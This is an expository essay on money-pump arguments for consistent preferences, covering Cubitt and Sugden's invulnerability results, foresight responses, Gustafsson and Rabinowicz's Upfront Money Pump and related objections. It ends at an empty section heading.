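# Cubitt and Sugden's "On Money Pumps" and the case for transitive preferences

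## The money pump and how foresight stops it

A money pump is a series of trades that leads someone with inconsistent preferences to pay for what they could have kept for free. Many economists and philosophers think the threat of such losses shows that rational preferences must be consistent. The economists Cubitt and Sugden (2001) dispute this in *On Money Pumps*, arguing that an agent can break all the standard consistency assumptions and still be safe from money pumps.

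### What counts as consistent

The assumptions start from one relation, "at least as preferred as". A person strictly prefers tea to coffee if tea is at least as preferred as coffee but not vice versa. If each is at least as preferred as the other, the person is indifferent between them, as most people are between two cans of the same soup. Decision theorists write A ≻ B for "the agent strictly prefers A to B", where the agent is whoever is choosing.

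Transitivity says that if X is at least as preferred as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferred as Z. Someone who likes plums at least as much as pears, and pears at least as much as apples, should like plums at least as much as apples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives a classic counterexample. In it, 1,000 cups of coffee stand in a row, the first with no sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a person who takes coffee black may well be indifferent between them. Transitivity would then require them to be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they clearly prefer the first.

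Acyclicity is a weaker condition, which requires only that no chain of strict preferences leads back to its start. The person with the 1,000 cups satisfies it, because all their strict preferences are for less sugar. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Gustafsson (2022) changes the example to produce a cycle, using three cups with one, two and three lumps. The drinker can't taste a difference of one lump, so they prefer the cup with less sugar for the sake of their health. They can taste a difference of two lumps, and then they prefer the sweeter cup. So they prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

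Cautious ways of comparing things can produce cycles like this. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), borrows a case from George Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red than box 2, box 2 a nicer green than box 3, and box 3 a nicer blue than box 1. The other differences in shade are too slight to see. Anyone who prefers a box that is better in one colour and no worse in the others will prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1.

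Completeness requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Someone who has no view on whether losing the pyramids at Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda violates this requirement. Having no view is different from indifference, which would mean judging the two losses equally bad. Preferences that are both complete and transitive form an ordering, such as a list of holiday destinations from best to worst, with ties allowed.

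Economists often study choices instead of preferences, using a choice function. It takes any menu of options and returns the ones the agent would be willing to choose, always at least one. If someone choosing among three restaurants would happily eat at either of the first two, their choice function returns those two. An ordering "rationalizes" a choice function when the function always returns the highest-ranked options on the menu. Plenty of sensible-looking behaviour can't be rationalized by any ordering. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest called Erna turns down the last apple in the bowl but takes the apple when there is also an orange, and no ranking of "apple" against "nothing" gives both choices.

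The sure-thing principle and expected utility concern options with uncertain results. By the sure-thing principle, if someone would prefer X to Y on learning that an event will happen, and also on learning that it won't, they should prefer X to Y before they know. The standard illustration comes from Savage, in *The sure-thing principle* (online edition 2012). A businessman is considering buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy.

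Expected utility puts numbers on this. Each outcome o gets a utility u(o), and the expected utility of an option X is the sum of these utilities weighted by their probabilities:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

An agent maximizes expected utility if they like X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as holiday destinations. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 if this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

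An agent with even one preference cycle can't be maximizing expected utility, because utilities are numbers and "greater than" is transitive. Conversely, if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy two conditions on lotteries, independence and continuity, the agent maximizes expected utility, at least where each option has finitely many possible outcomes. Gustafsson tries to defend each of these four conditions with a money pump or something close to one, so his defense depends heavily on whether the pumps work.

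### Three academic posts

The story behind the money pump goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes's *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955). A cynical head of department offers Mr. S. a choice of three posts: full professor at $5,000 a year (A), associate professor at $5,500 (B) or assistant professor at $6,000 (C). Mr. S. prefers A to B because the extra prestige outweighs the small difference in salary, and he prefers B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary between them is large enough to outweigh rank.

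Gustafsson retells this with a candidate who bribes a dean. The candidate has an offer of contract A and pays the dean $20 to exchange it for C, another $20 to exchange C for B, and another $20 to exchange B for A. The candidate is now back to contract A and $60 poorer, and the dean is suggesting C again.

The 1955 paper is less clearly about exploitation. Its main argument is that a rational choice picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and that Mr. S. can't make one because he prefers another post to whichever one he takes. The paper then adds the bribes to make the point vivid, crediting the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Mr. S. pays $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and $25 more to become a full professor. As he walks off, the head of department calls him back, having just remembered that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor. Gustafsson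 doubts that the story was meant to show someone paying for what they could have kept for free, and reads it as showing only that Mr. S. would regret any choice he made. The text fits this reading fairly well, because the story stops before Mr. S. makes the payment that would complete the circle. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, disagrees with Gustafsson about much else but agrees that the bribes are an illustration and that Mr. S.'s choices would be irrational even without them.

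The money pump would be unnecessary if the main argument were sound, but Rabinowicz points out a gap in that argument. On a natural reading, preferring B to C means thinking B is the right choice when only B and C are available, which needn't settle what to choose when A is available too. If three candidates each lose to one of the others in a majority vote, many people would say that all three are equally worthy of being chosen. A person with cyclic preferences could take the same view of the three posts and see nothing wrong with choosing any of them. The pump avoids this difficulty because the dean only ever offers a choice between two posts.

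### The standard pump

Later writers have cut the story down. In the version set out by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, only the last trade costs anything, since one payment is enough to make the point. The agent has the cycle A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and starts with A. Write A− for option A with a small sum of money taken away, and otherwise the same. An exploiter then makes up to three offers:

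1. C in exchange for A.
2. If the agent accepted the first offer, B in exchange for C.
3. If the agent also accepted the second offer, A− in exchange for B.

A refusal ends the trading, and the agent keeps whatever they are holding.

The agent prefers A to A− because they would rather have the money. They also prefer A− to B, assuming that someone who strictly prefers A to B would give up at least a tiny amount of money to get A instead. Without this assumption, an agent could escape every pump by never being willing to pay for anything. The agent also prefers C to A−, which is natural given that they prefer C even to A. These preferences stay the same throughout.

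An agent who follows what Gustafsson calls myopic choice treats each offer as if it were the last choice they would ever make. Starting with A, they trade it for C, which they prefer to A, then trade C for B, which they prefer to C, and then trade B for A−, which they prefer to B. They end with A−, though they could have kept A by refusing the first offer.

Making a plan at the start doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the agent considers every possible outcome (A, A−, B and C), rules out A− because it is plainly worse than A, and settles on B as an acceptable goal. They plan to accept two offers and then stop. But when the third offer arrives, A is no longer available, so the agent has to choose between A− and B, and takes A−. Their mistake was to pick a plan without asking whether they would carry it out.

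Even against agents like these, the money pump is more limited than people sometimes suppose. It works against cycles of strict preference, but Mongin (2012) observes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that this isn't enough to defend transitivity, because other patterns of preference also violate it. The person with the 1,000 cups of coffee, for example, has no cycle of strict preference. One could still try to pump them by swapping the first cup for the second, the second for the third and so on to the last, then charging them to get the first cup back. Davidson and colleagues use a similar series of swaps between equally preferred options to defend the transitivity of indifference. But someone who is indifferent between two cups has no reason to accept or refuse a swap, so they can stop at any point.

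### Looking ahead

Frederic Schick raised the best-known objection to the standard pump in "Dutch Bookies and Money Pumps" (1986). People notice when they are being exploited, and an agent who sees where the trades are heading can stop the pump by refusing one. Schick writes that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders", a line that Rabinowicz quotes.

Backward induction makes the objection precise. An agent who uses it predicts her later choices and uses those predictions to make her earlier ones, so the reasoning begins with the third offer. There she would choose A− over B. It makes no difference that A was available earlier, because backward induction relies here on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it.

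At the second offer, the agent can keep C or trade it for B. They know that if they take B, they will go on to trade it for A−, so they are effectively choosing between C and A−. They prefer C, so they would refuse the trade. At the first offer, the agent therefore knows that if they trade A for C, they will keep C. They prefer C to A, so they accept. The agent trades once, pays nothing, and ends up with something they prefer to what they had at the start.

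The candidate in the dean's office could reason in the same way, as long as the dean had only three offers and the candidate knew what they were. If they would rather be an assistant professor at a cost of $20 than a full professor at a cost of $60, they would probably pay $20 for the assistant professorship and stop there. If they had the opposite preference, they would foresee making all three trades, compare being a full professor at a cost of $60 with being one for free, and refuse the first offer. Rabinowicz works through both cases and gives a reason why the agent is safe that holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds. Refusing the first offer ends the trading and leaves the agent with what they already have, so an agent who correctly predicts where the trades will lead accepts the first offer only if they prefer that outcome to their starting point.

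A defender of the pump might reply that the exploiter should keep quiet about the later offers. The agent might then lose money, but the loss would be weak evidence that their preferences are irrational. Someone who sells an old painting for $50 to a dealer who knows it is worth $50,000 also does badly, but because they lack information. Rabinowicz argues that for a pump to show that certain preferences are irrational, it has to work against the agent by the agent's own standards and given what the agent knows. The agent must therefore know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan. Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments, accepts this requirement and makes it part of the definition of a money pump.

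So the standard pump fails whether or not agents know the offers. Those who don't may end with A−, but this doesn't show that they are irrational, and those who do can end with C. In the 1990s Edward McClennen and Rabinowicz argued that agents with cyclic preferences are safe from the pump if they look ahead.

Their argument depends on how the exploiter arranges the offers, and especially on the rule that one refusal ends the trading. A dean who came back the next morning with the same contract, or who made the offers in a different order, would pose a different problem. It remains open whether some other pump catches agents with foresight, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz maintain, or whether agents with inconsistent preferences can always avoid exploitation.

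## Cubitt and Sugden's case: safe from money pumps without consistent preferences

An agent who avoids a loss under one arrangement of offers may lose money under another, so we can't tell from the story of the dean's contracts alone whether money pumps justify the consistency assumptions. Cubitt and Sugden thought the question had remained unresolved partly because economists lacked a suitable framework for analysing it.

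Cubitt and Sugden's framework includes a formal definition of invulnerability to money pumps and a second requirement, maximal opportunism. They announce their results in the abstract without defining either term. Roughly, agents are invulnerable if nobody can money pump them, and maximally opportunist if they don't pass up available gains. Both requirements apply to how agents respond to offers, whatever preferences or rules produce those responses.

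### Why safety isn't enough

Invulnerability on its own is easy to achieve. Someone who starts with A and refuses every trade will end with A, whatever the exploiter offers. Their preferences can be cyclic, because they never act on them. But they would also turn down a swap of A for A plus $100, so a defender of the money-pump argument could fairly reply that they have avoided one kind of loss by accepting another. Cubitt and Sugden use maximal opportunism to answer this objection.

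Cubitt and Sugden show that behaviour that satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions can be both invulnerable and maximally opportunist. This isn't obvious, because someone who wants to take available gains has to accept some offers, and an exploiter can try to take advantage of each acceptance.

Some inconsistent agents can still be exploited. The myopic agent in the standard pump, for example, ends with A−. But one inconsistent agent who avoids exploitation is enough to refute the claim that avoiding it requires consistency. A defender of the money-pump argument has to add another principle of rationality that this agent violates.

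The result also applies to assumptions well beyond transitivity, including the sure-thing principle and the existence of an ordering that rationalizes the agent's choices, which requires completeness as well. An example using Savage's businessman, though not taken from the article, shows how someone might exploit an agent who violates the sure-thing principle. Suppose he would buy a property after either election result but would rather not buy it while the result is unknown. The seller will keep the offer open until after the election unless the businessman pays $10 to have it withdrawn now. If the businessman looks ahead, he sees that he will buy no matter who wins. He considers that as bad as buying now, so he pays the $10. He ends up without the property and $10 poorer, though he could have left the offer open and then turned it down for free.

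Foresight protects the agent in the standard pump but leads the businessman into a loss. He could avoid the loss if, once the votes are in, he remembered that he had decided against buying and stuck to that decision.

### An agent who remembers past offers

Memory can protect an agent with cyclic preferences too. Suppose, in another example that isn't from the article, that an agent picks A over B, B over C and C over A in straight choices between two options. The agent doesn't look ahead, but follows one extra rule, which is never to accept an option they have already given up or turned down if it now leaves them with less money.

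In the standard pump, this agent trades A for C and then C for B. The third offer is A−, which they would normally choose over B. But they remember giving up A, so they refuse and end with B. They pay nothing and don't need to predict any of the offers.

The online question *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why Gustafsson seems to leave memory out of the argument for acyclicity. It then attributes the agent's losses to myopia, which is a different failing from lack of memory. The agent in the illustration is completely myopic and still stops in time, while an agent who remembered nothing would avoid the losses by using backward induction.

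But an agent who stops at B started with A, which they would have chosen over B. An agent who used backward induction would have stopped at C, which they prefer to A. The loss is clearer in the dean's office, where every exchange costs $20. A candidate who follows the rule pays $20 to become an assistant professor and $20 more to become an associate professor, then refuses the last exchange. They are $40 poorer and have a post they like less than the one they started with. Yet they haven't paid for something they could have had for free, because the dean never offered the associate professorship without a fee.

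Whether the dean has exploited the candidate depends on what counts as a loss. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, uses a strict test, on which one option dominates another if it is the same except for having more money. By this test A dominates A−, but nothing the candidate could have had dominates an associate professorship at a cost of $40, so the candidate has not lost. If ending up with something worse by one's own preferences is enough, the candidate has clearly lost, but the same would be true of every other outcome on offer. The candidate prefers being an assistant professor at a cost of $20 to keeping the original post, prefers being an associate professor at a cost of $40 to that, and prefers the original post to being an associate professor at a cost of $40. Anyone who defends the second standard has to explain what the candidate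 should have done instead.

The order of the offers also affects which option the remembering agent ends up with. If they start with A and the exploiter offers C and then B, they finish with B. If the exploiter offers B first, they refuse it, then accept C and finish with C. The three options are the same in both cases, so a list of them isn't enough to predict the result.

One could try to make such an agent consistent by describing the options more finely. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, considers Tom, who would choose an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. If "taking the apple when the alternative is an orange" counts as a separate option, Tom's preferences are transitive. Sugden doubts that these redescribed preferences express what Tom values unless something explains why a fruit's value to Tom should depend on the alternative.

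The remembering agent does have an explanation, since taking A− after giving up A means losing money for nothing. A defender of the pump could then say that the agent never preferred A−, so described, to B, and so never had the preferences that the pump is supposed to exploit. This answers the counterexample, but if any pattern of choice becomes transitive once we describe the options finely enough, transitivity rules out very little, and a money pump argument for it would establish little.

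### What would restore consistency

Cubitt and Sugden also present two conditions that, combined with maximal opportunism, imply that some ordering rationalizes the agent's choice function and that the function satisfies the sure-thing principle. They don't name the two conditions in the abstract.

By the negative result, some agents are invulnerable and maximally opportunist but not consistent. The positive result implies that these agents must violate at least one of the two conditions, since they would be consistent if they satisfied both. An agent can therefore reject at least one condition without becoming exploitable or passing up gains, so fear of money pumps can't be the whole reason for accepting both.

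What might such a condition look like? There is a parallel in the debate over independence, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Independence requires that if lottery P is at least as preferred as lottery Q, this stays true when the agent mixes each of them with the same third lottery R in the same proportion:

If P ≽ Q, then pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R

Here ≽ means "at least as preferred as", and p is the probability of getting P or Q instead of R. Etchart-Vincent's *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (2002) discusses a theorem that goes back to the economist Peter Hammond. It concerns agents whose preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and continuous, who treat a lottery over lotteries as a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out, and who ignore the past, as decision-tree separability requires. Such agents will always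 carry out the plan they liked best at the start if and only if they satisfy independence.

Many people took this as an argument for independence, since agents who abandon their plans may be open to money pumps. Etchart-Vincent points out that one can equally read it as showing how to do without independence. Agents who let the past affect their choices, or who don't multiply out the probabilities in a multi-stage gamble, can violate independence and still carry out their plans. The argument for independence therefore needs a separate defence of the assumptions that rule these agents out.

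As far as their abstract shows, these aren't Cubitt and Sugden's two conditions, but the example of the remembering agent suggests that a ban on considering the past would matter for money pumps too. It would force the agent to treat the third offer as a simple choice between A− and B, and so to take A−. It would also force the businessman to buy after the election. Both are safer if they break the ban, so fear of exploitation gives them a reason to reject it.

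A defender could support the ban on other grounds. Refusing A− at the third offer won't bring A back. The agent has B and would rather have A−, but turns it down because of something they used to own. This looks like the mistake of someone who finishes a bad meal because they have already paid for it. It is a serious objection, and probably the best reason to doubt that the remembering agent is rational. But it is an objection to letting the past influence choices, and it would apply even if there were no exploiters.

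### When exploiters compete

Some people do lose money through inconsistency, and in later work Sugden asks how much this matters. Economists usually judge markets by how well they satisfy people's preferences, which is difficult if those preferences are incoherent. Sugden reports that when people in experiments face the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes, they choose differently about a quarter of the time. In another experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people whether they would listen to an annoying noise for a sum taken from the first three digits of their social security number, then had them state the lowest payment they would accept. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than the rest.

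Sugden's example is Joe, who can buy a lottery ticket for £11 and later sell it back for £9. The ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Joe values it at more than £11 when he is unhappy and less than £9 when he is happy, and he can't predict his moods. If he buys the ticket when unhappy and sells it back when happy, he loses £2 and no longer has the ticket.

Joe buys the ticket even when he foresees that he might sell it. Sugden supposes that, to unhappy Joe, not buying has a utility of 0, buying and keeping the ticket has a utility of 2, and buying and then selling has a utility of −1. Each mood is equally likely in the next period, so buying has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, and unhappy Joe buys. He would like to stop his happy self from selling, and his happy self would like to have stopped him from buying. Sugden argues that Joe, as a person who continues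 through both moods, can still value being free to buy when he wants to buy and to sell when he wants to sell.

This claim is about what Joe can value, and it doesn't show that his choices are rational. His case also differs from the standard pump, where the agent's preferences stay the same throughout. But the claim gives Sugden a way to judge markets without assuming that customers are consistent. In *Opportunity and preference learning*, Sugden says the project started from a hunch that the case for markets could hold even if the best explanations of human choice didn't rely on coherent preferences.

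Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, develops this idea in a model of an exchange economy where rational arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences, trade with consumers whose preferences may be incoherent. An earlier version, *The responsibility criterion*, interprets money pumps as benign on the whole when traders compete, even if people's preferences never become coherent.

Competition matters because arbitrageurs can take customers from one another. As a rough illustration, suppose several deans could supply the same three contracts. If one charged $20 per exchange, another could win the candidate's business by charging $19, and a third by charging $18. The fees would fall until they barely covered the paperwork. The candidate could still cycle through the contracts, but would pay very little to do so.

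"Benign" here refers to people's opportunities. Sugden uses a version of the opportunity criterion from a 2012 paper he wrote with Ben McQuillin. An arrangement meets this criterion if markets clear and it leaves out no feasible set of trades that everyone involved might conceivably want. Nobody has reason to want A− when they could have A, so an arrangement can leave out a set of trades that would give someone A− and still meet the criterion. A ban on all trade would prevent money pumps but fail the criterion, because it would also rule out trades that people might want. The 2012 paper, *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, extends the result to people like Joe whose preferences change over time, and treats some of their trades as voluntary exchanges between a person's earlier and later selves.

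The criterion doesn't guarantee that each consumer avoids losses, and Joe can still lose his £2. The harmless result also depends on competition among the traders. A dean who controlled all three contracts would face no competition and could keep charging $20 for each exchange as long as the candidate accepted.

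## Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's case: pumps that work against agents who look ahead

A dean who controls all three contracts also decides what happens after a refusal. In the standard pump a refusal ends the trading, so an agent who looks ahead can stop at C. In 1997 Rabinowicz realised that an exploiter could do better by being persistent. The offers are the same as before (C for A, then B for C, then A− for B), but there are always three rounds, and a refused offer is repeated in the next round. In the last round the agent accepts whatever is on offer, because they prefer it to what they hold. Reasoning backward from there, the agent sees that refusing once would leave them one trade short, with B instead of A−. They prefer A− to B, so they make all three trades.

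This assumes that agents would still trust their rationality after an irrational move. Suppose the agent thinks that accepting the first offer would be irrational, and that if they accepted it, they might blunder again by refusing the next two offers and end with C. Refusing the first offer would lead to B, which they prefer to C. So accepting would be irrational, and the agent's prediction is consistent. Gustafsson finds it implausible that rationality requires people to keep trusting themselves after they have gone wrong.

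Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001) found a problem without this weakness. The agent starts with A and could make three trades: A for B, B for C, and C for A+, which is A with some extra money. Any refusal ends the trading. The agent prefers C to A+, so they would refuse the third trade. Foreseeing this, they would refuse the second, because they prefer B to C, and likewise the first, because they prefer A to B. They keep A when they could have had A+. Nobody has exploited them, but they have passed up an available gain, which is roughly what Cubitt and Sugden's maximal opportunism rules out. Rabinowicz still thought that a pump that took money from such an agent would need the doubtful assumption about trust.

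### Paying at the start

The Upfront Money Pump, which Gustafsson and Rabinowicz published in 2020, shows that it doesn't. The agent has the usual preferences, A ≻ A− ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, and holds A. The exploiter makes up to three offers:

1. A− in exchange for A, which amounts to paying a small sum to keep A.
2. If the agent refused the first offer, B in exchange for A.
3. If the agent also refused the second offer, C in exchange for A.

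This time, accepting an offer ends the trading. In the dean's office, the candidate already has the full professorship, and the dean asks for $20 to close the file. If the candidate won't pay, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate professorship, and if they refuse that, for the assistant professorship. Both swaps are free.

At the third offer, the candidate would take the assistant professorship, which they prefer to the full professorship. So at the second offer they are effectively choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and they would take the associate professorship. The first offer is therefore effectively a choice between being a full professor with $20 less and being an associate professor. The candidate prefers the former, so they pay the $20. They could have kept the full professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

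In *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, Gustafsson (2024) restates the same argument using only words of one syllable. In a footnote, he remarks that the point "has not quite caught on yet" and cites works by Sergio Tenenbaum and Johann Frick from 2020 and 2022.

The pump works only on agents who look ahead. A myopic agent would refuse to swap A for A− and then for B, but would then swap it for C, ending with something they prefer to A without paying anything. The agent from the earlier example, who doesn't look ahead but remembers past offers, would do the same and so avoid both this pump and the standard one.

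Gustafsson and Rabinowicz discuss a pump by Tom Dougherty that doesn't rely on foresight. The agent owns one unit each of A, B and C, and can trade a unit of A for a second unit of C, then a unit of C for one of B, then a unit of B for one of A at a small cost. All three trades together leave the agent with the same goods and less money. The agent prefers to accept each offer, whatever they do about the others. But the goods have to come in interchangeable units, and the agent must want an extra unit just as much however many they already have. The argument also assumes that accepting one offer doesn't affect how the agent responds to the next.

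### Why it matters that each trade is final

In the Upfront Money Pump, every move that backward induction recommends ends the trading. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore need to assume only that the agent is rational, and trusts their own rationality, at points they can reach without having made an irrational move.

Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. The agent would then still be rational at the second offer. Suppose that refusing the second offer would be rational too. The agent would then expect to choose rationally at the third offer and take C. But they prefer B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and a rational agent would take B there. The agent therefore knows at the first offer that refusing leads to B. They prefer A− to B, so refusing the first offer isn't rational either.

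This proof doesn't depend on what the agent would do after a mistake. The same method fails for the pump with repeated offers because the agent has two more choices to make after accepting the first trade. If accepting that trade were irrational, the weaker assumption would not apply to those choices.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that paying is obviously rational for an agent who expects to end up with B otherwise. They are replying to the worry that paying is irrational too, which would leave the agent with no rational move.

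The sum can also be large. Suppose the agent would always pay one more cent to move to the option they prefer, however much they were already paying. The exploiter can then plan about a hundred million offers. The last is C for 1 cent, the one before it is B for 2 cents, the one before that is A for 3 cents, and so on back to the first offer, which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning as before, the agent accepts the first offer.

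### Whose mistake is it?

The agent who pays seems to be acting sensibly in a bad situation. Keeping A would take three refusals, and at the first offer the agent can't make their later self refuse C. Gustafsson accepts that paying is rational given the agent's preferences, and criticizes the preferences themselves. Because they are cyclic, the agent can't count on keeping A.

Rabinowicz was less sure that this discredits the preferences. The 2000 paper argues that being open to exploitation isn't by itself proof of irrationality, and the 2020 paper leaves the question open. One of the earlier paper's examples is a married couple with shared property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. An exploiter can get the wife to trade A for B, the husband to trade B for C, and the wife to trade C for A, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences and both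 can see what is happening, but together they lose money. Rabinowicz suggests that a person making decisions at different times may be in much the same position.

Rabinowicz partly concedes a weakness in this comparison. The husband and wife disagree, while the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout. Gustafsson uses this difference against a similar defence by Brian Hedden, which compares the agent to two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player does what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The dilemma arises only because the players want different things, so a person whose earlier and later selves want the same things should be able to coordinate better.

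### Refusing to pay anyway

An agent might refuse to pay, even knowing where that leads. Ahmed (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, defends cyclic preferences with a rule called self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, agents should avoid, where possible, moves that may lead to an outcome they would reject in a single choice among all available plans. In a footnote, Gustafsson credits Cubitt and Sugden with a similar idea but does not argue against their theorems there.

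To apply the rule, we need to know what the agent would reject if they could pick directly from A, A−, B and C. Whichever they picked, they would prefer another, so Gustafsson has them reject an option if they prefer some other option both to it and to everything it beats. This excludes A−, which beats only B, because the agent prefers A to both A− and B. B survives even though the agent prefers A to it, because B beats C and A doesn't. A and C survive for similar reasons.

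Paying at the first offer leads to A−, and refusing doesn't, so an agent who follows self-regulation refuses. At the second offer, the agent can still reach A, B and C, all acceptable. They foresee that they would take C at the third offer, and they prefer B to C, so they accept B. They end with B and have paid nothing.

But the candidate who refuses on principle to give the dean $20 becomes an associate professor, although they would rather be a full professor with $20 less. Gustafsson's main objection rests on this preference. The proof that refusing is irrational requires only that the agent knows refusing leads to B and prefers A− to B. It doesn't assume that the agent ignores self-regulation.

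Gustafsson reports two responses from Ahmed. One is that agents who follow self-regulation avoid exploitation even if backward induction shows that they are irrational. Gustafsson calls this irrelevant, because the question is whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. Gustafsson counts preferences as irrational if a possible situation forces people who have them to break some requirement of rationality, whether or not it is the requirement against being exploited.

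This is a fair reply to Ahmed, but accepting it means conceding something to Cubitt and Sugden, because an agent who ends with B for free hasn't paid for anything they could have kept. The case against this agent depends on backward induction.

Ahmed's other response challenges backward induction. Ahmed proposes that agents should take their later choices as fixed and pick a move whose outcome they would choose if they could pick any available sequence of choices. On this view, the agent should still reject A− because A is available, even though they won't end up with A. Gustafsson objects that this principle restates self-regulation in slightly different words, so it can't be used to defend self-regulation. He adds that expected utility maximizers can follow both Ahmed's principle and backward induction without conflict.

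Gustafsson seems to have the stronger argument here. The agent knows that they will never refuse all three offers, so it's hard to see why the possibility of keeping A should make them settle for B. Still, A is attainable when the dean asks for the $20, and an agent who gives weight to that hasn't contradicted themselves.

### A pump with a lottery

Gustafsson also looks for a pump that works even on agents who follow self-regulation. In one candidate, by John Cantwell, the agent first picks one of three further choices: A− or B, B− or C, and C− or A. The agent prefers the first option in each pair, so they always end up paying for something they could have had for free. But an agent who started with A might finish with C−, which they prefer to A, and the exploiter would have had to give up C to get the payment. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz don't count this as exploitation.

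Gustafsson's solution is to have the agent start with an equal chance of each of the three options. Suppose the dean is going to draw the candidate's contract from a hat, and that payments of $1 or $2 are too small to reverse any of the candidate's preferences. Before the draw, the candidate can pay $1 to be left alone afterwards. If they refuse, the dean will offer to exchange the drawn contract for one they prefer, for $2. The candidate would accept an assistant professorship in place of a full professorship, a full professorship in place of an associate professorship, and an associate professorship in place of an assistant professorship.

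| Contract drawn | Refuse every offer | Pay $1 before the draw | Refuse to pay, then accept the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A minus $1 | C minus $2 |
| B | B | B minus $1 | A minus $2 |
| C | C | C minus $1 | B minus $2 |

Each column gives the candidate a one-in-three chance of each post. The first column costs nothing, the second $1 and the third $2, so the candidate seems bound to prefer the first to the second and the second to the third. But the candidate knows they would accept the exchange after the draw, so the first column isn't a realistic prospect. They pay the $1, though they could have kept the original lottery for free.

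Self-regulation doesn't help here. In a single choice among all the plans, the candidate would reject both paying $1 and ending up $2 poorer, since the original lottery is better than either. Under the rule, they must avoid such outcomes where possible, but they can't avoid both. The move selected by backward induction is again final, so the argument assumes no more trust in one's own rationality than the Upfront Money Pump does.

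### Must the candidate prefer the cheaper lottery?

Gustafsson's argument needs a principle about lotteries. Suppose we can pair the outcomes of two lotteries so that the two outcomes in each pair are equally likely and differ only in that the second is worse in some way the agent cares about, such as having less money. If the agent prefers the first outcome in every pair, they should prefer the first lottery. The paired outcomes needn't come from the same draw. For example, "A minus $1" in the top row of the table is paired with "A minus $2" in the middle row.

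The principle sounds hard to deny, but in every row of the table the candidate prefers the last column to the first. If they draw A, they would rather have C minus $2; if they draw B, A minus $2; and if they draw C, B minus $2. Another attractive principle says that someone who would prefer the result of one lottery whatever happens should prefer that lottery. Gustafsson points out that the two principles give opposite answers here, so nobody with these cyclic preferences can satisfy both.

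A defender of cyclic preferences therefore has to give up at least one of the two principles. If the defender keeps Gustafsson's, the candidate pays $1. If the defender keeps the row-by-row principle instead, the candidate refuses, waits for the draw and pays $2 for a post they prefer to the one they drew.

The second candidate spends more money, but it's less clear that the dean has exploited them. By Sugden's strict test, the first candidate always loses, because they could have had whichever post they draw without paying the $1. The second candidate never loses. If they draw A, for example, they end with C minus $2, and after that draw they had no cheaper way to get C.

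So a defender can reject Gustafsson's principle without becoming exploitable in this strict sense. They must then say that the same three posts, at the same odds and with $2 less, can be the better prospect because of which draw leads to which post. This is hard to believe before the draw, and it counts against cyclic preferences. But this objection concerns how we should evaluate lotteries, and someone could accept it without worrying about money pumps.

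### Dropping the trades

In 2013 Gustafsson argued that the trades were unnecessary, because whichever of the three posts Mr. S. picked, he would prefer another. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that preferences between pairs needn't settle a choice among three, which is much the same reply Rabinowicz gave to the 1955 argument. Levy uses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home, since staying at home instead of climbing would seem cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured. Gustafsson had argued that which option the agent would choose doesn't matter, because they can be forced to choose something. Levy answers that forcing someone to choose doesn't show that they will be dissatisfied with the result. This reply doesn't affect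 the Upfront Money Pump, where backward induction reduces every step to a comparison between two outcomes.

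## Does avoiding exploitation require maximizing expected utility?

Each step of the Upfront Money Pump is a simple choice between two outcomes only because the agent ignores everything that can no longer happen. This assumption is called decision-tree separability, and Gustafsson takes it for granted until late in the book. A candidate who rejects it can keep the full professorship for free by deciding at the start to refuse all three of the dean's offers. They stick to this plan even when the dean offers the assistant professorship, which they would rather have. Edward McClennen defended this strategy, which he called resolute choice.

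### Keeping to a plan

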